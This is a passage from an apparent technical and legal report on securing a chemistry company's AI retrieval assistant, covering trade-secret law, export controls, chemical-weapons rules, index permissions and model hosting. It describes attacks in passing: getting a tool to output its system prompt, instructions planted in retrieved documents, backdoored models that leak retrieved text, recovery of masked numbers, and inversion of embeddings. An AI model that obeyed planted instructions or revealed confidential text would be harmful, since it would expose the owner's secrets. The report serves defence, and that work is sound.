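Under the DTSA, acquiring a secret is wrongful if the person uses "improper means", which include theft, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and electronic espionage. Reverse engineering, independent derivation and other lawful means are not improper. Someone who logs in with a stolen account has misrepresented who they are, and an employee who collects procedures for a new employer has breached a duty. The test is harder to apply to a customer, contractor or joint-venture partner who has a valid account and asks only questions that the software accepts.

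*OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical* might have settled this, although it concerned medicine. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI tool for doctors, sued in February 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the company accused Pathway, a rival, of using stolen medical credentials and getting the tool to output its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret.

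OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway in October 2025, before a judge had decided it, after Pathway was bought by Doximity, a company OpenEvidence was also suing. It dropped the suit without prejudice, so it can bring the claims again, and it planned to pursue them in its case against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). In April 2026, Chambers still described the main questions as unanswered.

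The person who questioned the assistant can argue that its owner built it to answer questions and gave them an account. If a legitimate user can get the information through patient questioning alone, a court might well call it readily ascertainable, or treat the questioning as a kind of reverse engineering. Troutman (2025), a law firm, asks whether details that users can freely get from a model can be a trade secret at all.

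The owner's best precedent is the Eleventh Circuit's *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2024). Compulife let anyone get free life-insurance quotes on its website. The defendants sent the site more than 800,000 automated requests in four days and took millions of quotes. The site had no limit on requests and no terms to accept. The first trial judge ruled for the defendants in 2018 because each quote was public. The appeals court disagreed in 2020, reasoning that Compulife had allowed the public to take as many quotes "as is humanly possible", but a robot can take more than any person could. Compulife won a second trial, and the appeals court affirmed in 2024.

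The court relied on *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), in which photographers took pictures from an aeroplane of a half-built methanol plant whose layout could reveal a secret process. They didn't trespass or break any aviation law, but the 1970 court still called their method improper, because an owner who takes reasonable precautions shouldn't have to put a roof over a construction site.

Diaz, Colomar Garcia and colleagues (2024), the lawyers who asked the Supreme Court to review *Compulife*, object in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the ruling makes a lawful act unlawful because a computer does it faster. They would prefer a plain rule that anyone may collect public data. McCarthy also criticized the 2020 decision in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, calling it the first from a federal appeals court in over five years to widen liability for automated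 collection. Even in the 2024 opinion, the court accepts that such collection can be legitimate, and it stresses that these defendants had copied the order of Compulife's own code to make their requests work.

Most extraction from a chemistry assistant would differ from the scraping in *Compulife*, where the defendants sent about 200,000 requests a day to Compulife's website. Fennmoor's whole staff asks 1,000 questions a day. A patient contractor asking ten questions a day could collect a hundred procedures in two weeks, working by hand and without copied code. *Compulife* would help an owner much less against that contractor than against a script that copies the whole index overnight.

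The owner would probably need a contract instead. If the terms forbid collecting procedures for any purpose outside the project, a contractor who does so breaches a duty. Without such terms, the contractor seems to have the better argument under US law, at least until a court rules otherwise. The EU directive protects owners slightly more because it also makes acquisition unlawful when it is "contrary to honest commercial practices", which is broad enough to cover slow, deliberate copying. But it allows people to study and test a product they lawfully hold unless they are under a valid duty not to acquire the secret, so even in Europe a company should put that duty in the contract.

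An assistant can also reveal a secret to an outsider who wasn't looking for it. In *TransPerfect v. Lionbridge*, a judge found that a company that accidentally revealed secrets during merger talks couldn't accuse the recipient of acquiring them improperly, as Steptoe's *Judge Cote Acquiring Trade Secrets Accidentally Produced in Deal Diligence* explains. But the DTSA restricts what recipients may do if they learn, before materially changing their position, that they got a secret by mistake, so the owner has a reason to tell them quickly.

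### When an answer counts as an export

Export law can apply to an assistant's answer even if the answer stays inside the building. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, an export includes sending controlled technology out of the country "in any manner" and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The second kind is called a deemed export. "Technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and a release can happen through a written exchange or an inspection that reveals the technology. An on-screen answer or summary fits that description if it contains the controlled details.

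US citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status are not foreign persons under these rules. A release to anyone else counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

Most synthesis procedures can be exported to most countries without a licence. The strict rules apply to technology on the Commerce Control List, where the need for a licence depends on the destination. Entry 1E001 on that list covers technology for developing and producing many listed chemicals and materials. Unlisted technology can still need a licence if the exporter knows that it will be used to make chemical weapons. Published information, including journal articles and open patents, is generally outside the regulations. The most dangerous procedure in an archive may therefore need no licence because it was published decades ago, while an unpublished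 improvement to it does.

Suppose an American company with laboratories in Ohio and Belgium has one unpublished procedure on the list, and five chemists ask the assistant about it. Showing the answer to a US citizen in Ohio, or to an Indian citizen there with permanent residency, is not an export. Showing it to an Indian citizen in Ohio on a work visa is a deemed export to India, and showing it to a Belgian in Antwerp is an ordinary export to Belgium. If the reader in Antwerp is an Indian citizen, the company must also check whether the release counts as a deemed re-export to India, although the regulations exempt some employees abroad. If the American chemist opens the answer on a trip to Mumbai, it has left the country, and the company needs either a licence or an exception that covers travelling staff.

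Chemical-warfare agents themselves fall under separate State Department rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which are stricter about nationality. A release inside the United States counts as an export to every country where the reader holds or has ever held citizenship, or currently holds permanent residency.

Under the EU's dual-use regulation, 2021/821, export controls depend mainly on location. Making listed technology available electronically to someone outside the EU's customs territory is an export, regardless of that person's nationality. Showing the same text to a foreign colleague in Antwerp generally is not, though a separate rule covers technical assistance linked to weapons. An assistant that serves laboratories inside and outside the EU therefore needs data on each reader's location and, for US technology, their citizenship and residency. Someone with export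 training also has to determine which procedures are listed before the assistant retrieves anything, because a language model's guess is not an adequate basis for an export decision.

Sending a controlled passage to a model on a server abroad is an export, even if the reader is in the United States. Under certain conditions, US regulations exempt technology that stays encrypted from sender to recipient. This exemption helps with cloud storage but much less with an assistant, because the model has to process unencrypted text.

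The US government can impose civil penalties for export violations without proving intent. Wilful ones can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member countries and an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It treats toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. Under this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, a chemical used as a raw material in a dye works can be a chemical weapon if someone keeps it for a prohibited purpose.

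The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion covers even toxic chemicals that nobody has invented yet. The Convention's three schedules of chemicals determine what companies must declare and what inspectors check, but they don't define chemical weapons. An assistant that blocks only scheduled chemicals will therefore miss substances the Convention covers. It will also obstruct some legitimate work, since industry uses several scheduled chemicals in large amounts. A better list can't fix this completely, because the criterion depends on a chemical's intended use and the assistant receives only a question.

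A written procedure is not a chemical, so it can't be a chemical weapon under this definition. But the Convention forbids its members to assist anyone "in any way" with prohibited activities and requires them to pass criminal laws against the same conduct. US law makes it a crime to assist someone in making a chemical weapon. A separate statute punishes distributing information about making weapons of mass destruction, including chemical weapons, if the distributor intends it to be used in a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way.

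A company whose assistant answers a well-disguised request would normally have neither that intention nor that knowledge. Its legal position would be worse if an employee had read a log in which the user stated a harmful purpose and the company had left the account open. Criminal law therefore does little to make a company screen for hazardous releases in advance. Civil liability for negligence may do more, but Fennmoor's best reason for screening is still to prevent harm.

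### Managed access, and where the comparison fails

Chemical companies have dealt with the conflict between disclosure and secrecy before. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention extend far beyond weapons makers. A plant that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of ordinary organic chemicals may have to declare itself and admit inspectors, who could see information valuable to competitors.

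The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex is meant to protect companies from having their confidential information exposed. The OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs to do its job, and its staff may share confidential information internally only with colleagues who need to know. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Countries may take whatever measures they consider necessary to protect confidentiality, provided they demonstrate that they are complying with the Convention. The Director-General investigates breaches, but the OPCW is not liable for those committed by its staff.

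The Chemical Weapons Convention's managed-access rules, which let an inspected country protect confidential information, are most detailed for challenge inspections. A country that suspects another of a violation can demand one, but none did in the Convention's first 25 years. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products. If it refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing prohibited is going on there.

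This works because inspectors only need to know whether a plant is making weapons, and a host can often show that it isn't without revealing how it makes dye. A company could set up its assistant in a similar way, so that a chemist outside a project could learn that someone has already tried a reaction, and whom to ask about it, without seeing the procedure.

But a chemist on the project needs the procedure itself, and a covered version would be useless. Inspectors are also few, named and escorted, and a challenge inspection normally lasts no more than 84 hours, whereas an assistant's users can come back every day for a year and accumulate small disclosures. The host's staff can negotiate each step with an inspector in person, but the assistant has to decide within seconds. Finally, inspectors are there to check the company, so they can largely be trusted with what they see. Someone who asks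 the assistant for a hazardous procedure may want to hurt people, and a secrecy agreement won't stop a person with that aim.

### Duties by type of procedure

The table is for a company with sites in the United States and the EU.

| Type of procedure | Trade-secret law | Export law | Chemical-weapons law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and on no control list, like most dye and drug processes | Limit access to people who need it, bind them by contract, and record exactly what is secret | Usually no licence; check for embargoed countries and barred recipients | Declare the plant if its output passes the Convention's thresholds |
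| Unpublished and on a control list | The same, if the procedure has commercial value | Check the reader's location and, for US technology, citizenship and residency before retrieval; get a licence where needed | Declare scheduled chemicals above the thresholds; never help anyone known to want a weapon |
| Hazardous but already published | None for the published text; unpublished refinements may qualify | Generally none for the published text; refinements may be controlled | No general duty to withhold the text; never help anyone known to want a weapon |
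| Received in confidence from a partner | Follow the contract, which may forbid indexing the record or sending it to an outside model | As for the company's own records, plus any conditions in the partner's licence | As for the company's own records |
| Published and harmless | None | Generally none | None for the text; the plant may still need to declare its output |

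## Deciding which procedures go into the index and who may retrieve them

Fennmoor's two review teams have sorted its 20,000 procedures into four groups, and its lawyers know which laws apply to each. Someone still has to use this information to build an index. The work is mostly clerical and takes months, so a company will be tempted to connect the assistant to the shared drive and rely on the existing permissions.

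### Inventory and labels

An inventory covers every place where chemists keep procedures, including electronic notebooks, scanned paper notebooks, project folders and former employees' drives. For each record, it lists the author, the project, the location of any copies and a current employee responsible for it. Fennmoor finds that its 20,000 procedures fill 26,000 files, because chemists save copies of procedures they might need again.

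Each record needs separate labels for secrecy and hazard. The secrecy label lists the project that owns the procedure, the people who may read it, any contract with a partner, the export classification (which can restrict readers by nationality or location) and the next review date. The hazard label shows whether the procedure would help someone make a dangerous substance, and only a chemist who knows those hazards can assign it. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, a guide from a software security non-profit, recommends classifying records and reviewing what happens when collections are combined. This advice is general, and there seems to be no public scheme for labelling chemical hazards in an index.

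The indexing software has to copy both labels to every passage, because the assistant retrieves passages without the rest of the document. The labels should stay in the permission system and out of the searchable text. Otherwise anyone with an account could ask for a list of the company's 150 most dangerous procedures.

Random spot checks are a poor way to find missed hazards. If a second chemist rereads 300 of the 16,880 procedures in Fennmoor's "neither" group and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. That would be about 169 procedures, more than all the hazardous ones Fennmoor knows about. The second chemist should instead check where missed hazards are likely, such as in discontinued product lines and departments that worked with toxic materials.

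### Leaving records out

Leaving a procedure out of the index is the most dependable control, since no bug or stolen password can make the assistant retrieve a record that isn't there. Fennmoor leaves out the 6,000 duplicate files, which would add nothing to the answers and create more permissions that could be set incorrectly. It also leaves out the 30 procedures that are both secret and hazardous.

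Plausible use in someone's current work is a better test for indexing a record than its age. The dye chemist's 2009 report shows that age is a bad reason to exclude a record. If nobody can think of a use for a record, it can stay in the archive, where a person can still find it.

### Attaching permissions and rechecking them

Most large companies give permissions to roles, such as "chemist on project 12", and then give roles to people. A user can read everything that any of their roles allows. This saves administrators a lot of work, but people accumulate roles as they change projects. Fennmoor has 33 projects, each with about ten chemists and 90 secret procedures. Someone who has worked on five of them and kept every role can read 450 secret procedures instead of 90.

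Project roles should therefore expire, perhaps every six months, unless the project leader renews them. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI systems, recommends that retrieval check such time limits along with identity, role and the classification of the data. It also recommends recording the user, the query, the source version and the reason for each decision to allow or refuse access. Without that record, Fennmoor couldn't later work out who had been able to read a procedure on a given day.

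The assistant should check permissions each time someone asks a question. If it uses a list copied overnight, a chemist who resigns at nine in the morning can keep asking questions until midnight. Saved conversations and stored answers need the same check as the index, because they may contain text retrieved before a permission changed. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on shared assistants, reports that shared caches and retrieval systems can expose one department's information to another, and that deletions and access controls don't always take effect consistently for every user.

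### Why the check has to come before the model

An alternative that looks easier is to give the model all of the search's best matches, along with an instruction saying which projects the user may not hear about. *ACCESS DENIED INC*, a 2025 test of how well models follow a company's access rules, makes a fair point in favour of something like this in its introduction. Filtering documents beforehand can stop a model from combining insights across sources. For example, a chemist might never learn that another team's similar reaction overheated.

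Once a confidential procedure is in the prompt, only the model's judgement protects it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data in a prompt. He recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model, and favours the rule that a model handling a party's information should drop to that party's privileges. For a chemistry assistant, this means running each search with the access rights of the person who asked. Redmond Magazine's *Best Practices for Securing AI Systems* (2024) also states that authorisation "should always reside outside the LLM".

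Tests in other kinds of office work show how often a model's judgement fails. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 125 workplace tasks in which an agent had to write to someone using retrieved text. Each task normally had four pieces of information the recipient needed and four they shouldn't get. Across nine models, at least one sensitive piece leaked in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. The model that leaked least, DeepSeek-R1, passed on only 53% of the information the recipient needed, and more useful models generally leaked more. The models are old now, but bigger models and longer reasoning didn't fix the problem.

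A model can also leak information without repeating it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, told models to keep a word secret and then write a story. The word never appeared, but a second model could tell which of two stories was written by a model keeping that word secret up to 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. Short jokes revealed nothing and most models' essays revealed very little, so a terse answer about yields may be safer than a story. However, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that models that refused every direct request for a short secret number could still reveal it through ordinary answers. Reaction temperatures and yields are also short numbers. A procedure contains dozens of them, so this finding doesn't show that anyone could recover a whole process, but it's a good reason to keep the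 text of confidential procedures away from the model.

A company might use a second language model to decide which documents a user may see. *ARBITER* (2025) tested such a filter on synthetic data and reported 85% accuracy. At that rate, Fennmoor's filter would make about 150 wrong decisions in every 1,000, including leaks and refusals that annoy people. An ordinary database lookup avoids this problem if the labels are right.

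*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that even a document the user is allowed to read may contain instructions planted by an attacker, which the model may follow. Checking permissions first keeps forbidden passages out of the prompt, where those instructions could expose them, but any tools the model can use need the same limits.

Fennmoor can put the safety lesson from the overheated reaction in a separate record that everyone may read, with the process details removed, so that it reaches chemists who would otherwise not hear about it. Someone has to write that record, and Fennmoor should treat this as part of the work of filtering.

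### One index, many indexes or a list of names

The simplest layout is a single index in which the search engine considers only passages the user may see. Many systems instead search everything and discard the forbidden results afterwards. This keeps secrets from the model if the discarding happens early enough, before any reranking model reads the passages, but it can ruin the answers. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, measure the problem with an inflation factor:

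λ = passages in the index / passages in it that the user may read

To get k usable passages, the search has to collect about λ × k candidates. If a Fennmoor chemist can read 500 of 19,970 procedures, all of similar length, λ is about 40, so finding twenty usable passages means collecting about 800. If the system collected only twenty, and permitted passages were spread randomly through the results, it would keep half a passage on average. It would keep more in practice because chemists mostly ask about their own projects, but the assistant would still miss records that the user is allowed to read.

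With so few permitted procedures, checking permissions before the search takes little computing time. To save time, searches of large indexes usually follow links between neighbouring embeddings, which can miss some good matches. For small groups, Han and colleagues compare the question with every passage instead, because that is faster. Five hundred procedures of perhaps twenty passages each require 10,000 comparisons, which an ordinary server can do in a fraction of a second without missing anything. Most of the upkeep is in the permission table, where an error can expose any record in the index.

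Separate indexes by project limit that damage, because a search of one project's index can't return another project's passages. Answers about the project itself are as good as before, but material that everyone shares has to be copied into every index. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which giving every role its own index took 27 times the storage of a single index. At Fennmoor, copying the 17,000 non-secret procedures into each of 33 project indexes and adding the 2,970 secret ones would make 563,970 entries, about 28 times the original number. Storage is cheap, but every correction or deletion of a shared procedure would have to be made in 33 indexes. The paper's compromise, in which indexes overlap only where it helps most, was up to six times faster than filtering a single index and took 1.4 times the storage.

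Separate indexes make some changes easier. Removing a role's records from one large linked index can break the links between the remaining passages and force a complete rebuild, according to Han and colleagues, whereas in a divided index the change can be limited to the affected part. A company that often sells or merges businesses would value this more than a company whose projects last for decades.

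If the index contains summaries instead of procedures, a chemist might learn that someone tried the reaction in 2009 and that a named custodian has the report. The assistant can't say what the yield was or why a batch failed, so it loses most of its usefulness. Chemists have to wait for the custodian to provide those details, and custodians eventually retire. At ten minutes each, writing summaries would take over 3,300 hours for 20,000 procedures but only five hours for 30.

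The summaries can also leak secrets. *CanaryBench* (2026), which studies summaries of chatbot conversations, explains that a summary that copies text from its source can reproduce secrets word for word. It is safer for software to fill in a few fixed fields from the inventory, such as product family, year and custodian, or for a person to write the most sensitive summaries.

### Unlabelled notebooks, copies and open folders

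An old laboratory notebook may cover three projects and a dozen years, with only a name on the cover. A model can't reliably tell which pages are confidential. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) gave five models 60 office tasks that would break company policy, and removed every sign of the policy from the files. The models broke it in 54 to 59 of the tasks. In a further test, a filter that used only content was right 68.8% of the time, and one that used the company's records about people and documents was right 93% of the time. Notebooks should therefore stay out of the index until someone has labelled them. Fennmoor can list the unlabelled ones by author and years, and have a chemist review one when somebody asks for it, to avoid spending months on notebooks nobody wants.

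Confidential text is harder to catch once it has been copied into other documents, because the label on the original procedure isn't copied with it. A process chemist might paste a confidential step into a monthly report, and a manager might then paste the report into slides that end up in a folder for new starters. Software can look for these copies by comparing the embedding of each new passage with those of the labelled ones, and giving any close match the stricter label until a person has checked it. This will produce many false alarms, since half the procedures in an archive may describe the same routine washing and drying. It may also miss a table of settings that someone has retyped as a sentence.

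Other files have always had the wrong permissions, but it never mattered. In one of Wu and Gong's examples, a user asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a document on pay and headcount that the personnel department had put there temporarily, and the agent shares that too. If a process report is in an open folder, an assistant will retrieve it the first time someone asks a relevant question.

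Fennmoor deals with this by showing a user a passage only if both the original file's access rules and the secrecy label allow it, so overly broad folder permissions can't override the label. Before launch, someone should also list every secret procedure that far more people can open than work on its project. Most of these permissions can be fixed quickly.

### Harmless pieces that reveal a process together

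Both of Fennmoor's teams judged procedures one at a time, but a user can combine them. One ordinary record might describe how to make a dye intermediate, another how to purify a similar product, and a third which impurities the plant tests for. A rival with all three might be able to work out most of a process that Fennmoor keeps secret.

Intelligence agencies have worried for decades that secrets can be pieced together from information that doesn't reveal them on its own. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) describes a 1951 case in which most of a classified order of battle, the list of a military's units and their organisation, was reconstructed from public sources alone. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests AI agents on the same problem, using sensitive facts that no single agent can see but that someone can derive by questioning several.

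Nobody can check every combination. Fennmoor's 16,880 ordinary procedures form more than 142 million pairs, and many processes would take three or more records to reconstruct. It is more practical for a company to start with its most valuable processes. For each one, it can ask a process chemist what a rival would need to know and where else in the archive those facts appear. It can then restrict whichever piece of that information people outside the project use least. This takes perhaps a day per process, and it will miss combinations that the chemist doesn't think of.

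Limiting how much each person can read helps protect processes that could be pieced together from several procedures. Suppose Fennmoor lets each account read one procedure in 40, and four scattered procedures together reveal a process. If access to each procedure were independent, the chance that a given account could read all four would be about 1 in 2.6 million. The real chance is much higher, because the same people tend to have access to related records. The limit is therefore much more effective against someone from another department than against a chemist on the neighbouring project, where it offers very little protection.

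### What Fennmoor's chemists lose and what a stolen account can reach

Fennmoor combines the three layouts. Its 17,000 non-secret procedures go into a common index with permission checks before the search, and 2,970 secret ones go into 33 small project indexes. The other 30, which are both secret and hazardous, stay out of the indexes, and for these the assistant can show only a handwritten card with a subject and a custodian's name.

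A typical chemist can read about 500 procedures, made up of their project's 90 confidential procedures and the 410 others closest to their work. Ordinary procedures remain open to all staff, but nobody has them all at once. If the best match is outside the 500, the assistant shows the summary fields of that record, and the chemist can add the full record without approval up to ten times a month. Each addition removes the record they have gone longest without using. Hazardous records and other projects' confidential procedures need approval.

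If the 500 procedures cover 90% of questions, about 100 of the 1,000 daily questions will end in a summary and an extra click. At around 2,100 a month, or seven per user, most people will stay under the limit and a few will complain. Questions about the archive as a whole will suffer more. A chemist who asks which solvent has worked best across forty years of similar reactions will get an answer based on 2.5% of the evidence, and may not realise it unless the assistant says so. Fennmoor could have a small team run such studies separately and publish the results internally.

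The table shows what a thief could read on the first day with one typical chemist's account, assuming hazardous records are spread evenly among the non-secret ones.

| Set-up | Procedures | Secret | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything indexed, no permission checks | 20,000 | 3,000 | 150 |
| The 30 left out | 19,970 | 2,970 | 120 |
| Project permissions added | 17,090 | 90 | 120 |
| Limit of about 500 added | 500 | 90 | About 3 |

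Project permissions provide almost all the protection for trade secrets, and the limit of 500 protects none of the 90 that remain accessible. At the disputed Enviro Tech average, those 90 are worth about $2.4 million to a rival. They might be worth more because they are one project's complete records, with no gaps for a thief to fill. The limit mainly prevents theft of the ordinary archive. A thief who keeps access to the account for a month gets ten more procedures instead of 16,000.

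About three hazardous procedures can still be retrieved, and one may be enough for someone planning harm, so Fennmoor also has to check what the assistant puts in its answers.

None of these limits apply to the assistant's service account, which reads the archive for all users. Anyone who stole its password could copy all 19,970 indexed procedures without going through the assistant. Fennmoor can reduce the damage by giving each project index its own credentials, so that the account for the common index could read the 17,000 procedures there but none of the secret ones.

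## Choosing where the model runs and what outside parties can see

Fennmoor's permission checks control which of its staff can read a passage. If the model runs on another company's computers, that company can hold a copy of text that many of Fennmoor's own chemists aren't allowed to see.

### Three places to run the model

Fennmoor could run a downloaded model on its own servers. Prompts, passages, embeddings and logs would all stay inside the company, which would decide how long to keep them. The main drawback is cost. Suitable processors start at about $25,000 each (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy-Preserving RAG by Concealing Sensitive Information from External LLMs*), and a large model usually needs several. Four would cost about $100,000, plus networking, maintenance and staff. A small business might not be able to afford that, but a chemical company with 3,000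 trade secrets probably can. Downloadable models tend to be weaker than the best online ones, though this matters less for an assistant that mostly draws its answers from retrieved passages. The model also has to come from a trustworthy source, because a third party can build one that leaks the text it retrieves. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) showed this with medical, email and programming data.

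In a private cloud service, Fennmoor would rent a model within its own account at a provider such as Microsoft. The provider's machines process the prompts and passages as readable text and often store the index and embeddings too. The model's developer normally receives nothing. Microsoft's 2025 terms for Azure OpenAI, for example, ruled out passing prompts to OpenAI or training on them. But Microsoft could keep prompts for up to 30 days to check for abuse, unless the customer had an exemption.

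When a chemist uses a public service, the text goes to the model's supplier through its website or API. OpenAI's 2025 business terms excluded training by default and allowed it to keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days, though approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Consumer accounts are riskier, and a chemist who pastes a procedure into a personal account bypasses all of Fennmoor's controls. Since 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms have let it train on chats with the user's permission and keep those chats for up to five years. *Tons of Peoples’ Claude Chats and Creations are Exposed on Google* (Cox, July 2026) reported that many users' chats were appearing in search results.

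The stated periods also have exceptions. Suppliers can usually keep text longer if their filters flag it as possible misuse, for up to two years under Anthropic's 2025 terms. For a chemical company, the text kept longest may therefore be about its most hazardous chemistry. Courts can also override the terms. In May 2025, a US judge in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order didn't affect customers with zero-retention agreements, since OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

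Retention matters because even ordinary use gradually copies the archive to the supplier. Fennmoor sends the model 7,000 passages a day, seven for each of 1,000 questions. If the archive holds about 400,000 passages and questions draw on them evenly, a supplier that keeps prompts for 30 days (21 working days) would hold about 31% of the archive at any time. A supplier that deleted nothing would have almost 99% after a year. Real questions draw repeatedly on the same popular records, so the true figures would be lower, but no single user could collect that much.

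| | Company hardware | Private cloud service | Public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and passages | Company only | Cloud provider processes them; the model's developer normally doesn't receive them | The model's supplier |
| Embeddings | Company only | Company's account, on the provider's machines | Company, or the supplier if it also runs the search |
| Logs | Company, for as long as it chooses | Company's account, plus any copy the provider keeps for abuse checks | Supplier, from zero days to several years |
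| Main contract | Model licence | Cloud agreement, often negotiable | Business terms, or consumer terms that the user accepts alone |

Suppliers often revise their terms, so Fennmoor should use the 2025 examples only as a guide to what to ask for. Its own contract should specify the retention period (including for flagged text), the countries where the machines are, and the subcontractors. It should also ban training on Fennmoor's data and require the supplier to tell Fennmoor about any court order covering that data.

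### Masking names and numbers

A company can disguise its text before sending it to an outside model. In the system that Almohaimeed and colleagues tested, a small model on the company's own computer finds the sensitive names and numbers in the question and the retrieved text, and chooses a stand-in for each. In their example, New Zealand becomes Australia and a figure of 4.2% becomes 5%. The outside model answers "5%", and the company's software changes this back to 4.2% before the user sees it.

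The researchers asked 600 questions about 300 short documents on subjects such as law, cars and finance. The best version hid the fact needed for the answer 89.67% of the time. In 83.67% of cases it both hid the fact and gave the user the right answer, whereas the outside model got 99.33% right when it saw the original text. Across all sensitive items, not just the one the question was about, the best small model correctly replaced only 77.83%. The documents had about 15 such items each, so it failed on more than three per document on average, and would fail on about 23 of the 105 items in seven similar passages.

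Chemistry was one of the subjects used to train the small models, but the team didn't test them on it. The results would probably be worse, because a synthesis procedure is full of numbers and the numbers are often the secret. A model can't explain why a yield fell if someone has changed the temperature, the solvent and the amounts, whereas it can discuss a contract without knowing the client's real name. A good substitute for a solvent would need a similar boiling point and similar behaviour in the reaction, so it would reveal nearly as much to a competitor as the original.

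Changing the numbers back can also go wrong. Suppose a dye process runs at 60 °C, the software disguises this as 45 °C, and the outside model's output is to raise the temperature slightly, to 50 °C. The replacement table has no entry for 50, so the chemist receives advice to raise the temperature to 50 °C, ten degrees below the current temperature. Masking works for looking up recorded values, which a local model can do anyway, but fails for the questions that might justify paying for a stronger model.

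Disguised numbers also become easier to recover as questions accumulate. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated small businesses that keep asking a cloud model about the same prices and costs. The model's simulated supplier knew how each disguise worked and what profit margins were typical in each trade, but not the secret settings. After one question, three of the four disguises gave it almost no help in guessing a firm's margin. After 16 linked questions, each disguised with new secret settings, its rate of guessing the margin to within five percentage points rose from 25.0% to 59.4% against one of those three.

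New settings for every question sound safer, but they give the supplier another independent reading of the same number. Suppose a disguise multiplies a price by a random factor between a and b, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. After n questions, the range of prices that fit everything the supplier has seen has an expected width, in logarithms, of

2 log(b/a) / (n + 1)

With the study's factors of 0.1 to 10, one question leaves a hundredfold range, and sixteen typically leave less than a twofold range. Reusing one setting was safer in the study's direct comparison. The supplier recovered a share of margins 29.4 percentage points lower because each new question only repeated the same reading.

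These businesses were invented and none made chemicals, but the pattern fits a chemist troubleshooting a process. Together, the ten chemists on a Fennmoor project ask about 33 questions a day, so they would reach 16 by lunchtime. The fourth disguise is an even clearer warning because it multiplied all of a firm's prices by the same factor, which left their ratios unchanged and exposed every margin after a single question. If Fennmoor did this to the amounts in a procedure, it would reveal the proportions, which are what a competitor needs.

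### Encrypted retrieval

Encryption leaves the numbers intact, so it avoids the problems of masking. In *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025) encrypt both the passages and their embeddings before storing them. They tried ten published attacks on collections of email, medical, legal and financial text, and report 0% leakage in every test.

The 0% figure depends heavily on the paper's assumptions. The paper assumes that an attacker can't log in as the data's owner, so the assistant searches only public documents for the attacker and has no private text to reveal. The security proof also assumes that the attacker sees only stored data and that special hardware protects the keys. These assumptions exclude an employee with a valid account or a thief with a stolen password. The system also decrypts passages before the model reads them, so an outside supplier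 running the model would receive them as plain text. The 0% is a reasonable result for a stolen disk, but it is almost no help in judging what Fennmoor's supplier could see.

The design also gives each user a separate encrypted collection, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge could conflict with searches across many users' content. A company archive is meant to be shared, so Fennmoor would have to encrypt by project instead. Fennmoor should still encrypt its index and backups, because doing so adds little overhead and protects the contents if someone steals the stored files.

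Some cloud providers now run models on protected hardware, which keeps text encrypted in memory. Unlike ordinary encrypted storage, this makes the text much harder for the provider's staff to read even while the model is using it. The customer still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have published attacks on earlier hardware of this kind.

### Turning embeddings and fingerprints back into text and structures

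If a supplier holds only the embeddings and the customer keeps the readable text, the text is less protected than it seems. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues showed that someone can learn about the underlying documents without knowing which model produced the embeddings.

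Passages in a chemistry index are often 128 to 512 tokens long, and recovering the exact text gets harder as passages get longer. There seems to be no public test of this on synthesis procedures. A reconstruction might get the reaction right but the temperature wrong, which would make it much less useful to a competitor. It could still be valuable if it revealed the name of an unpublished product or the fact that Fennmoor is working on it.

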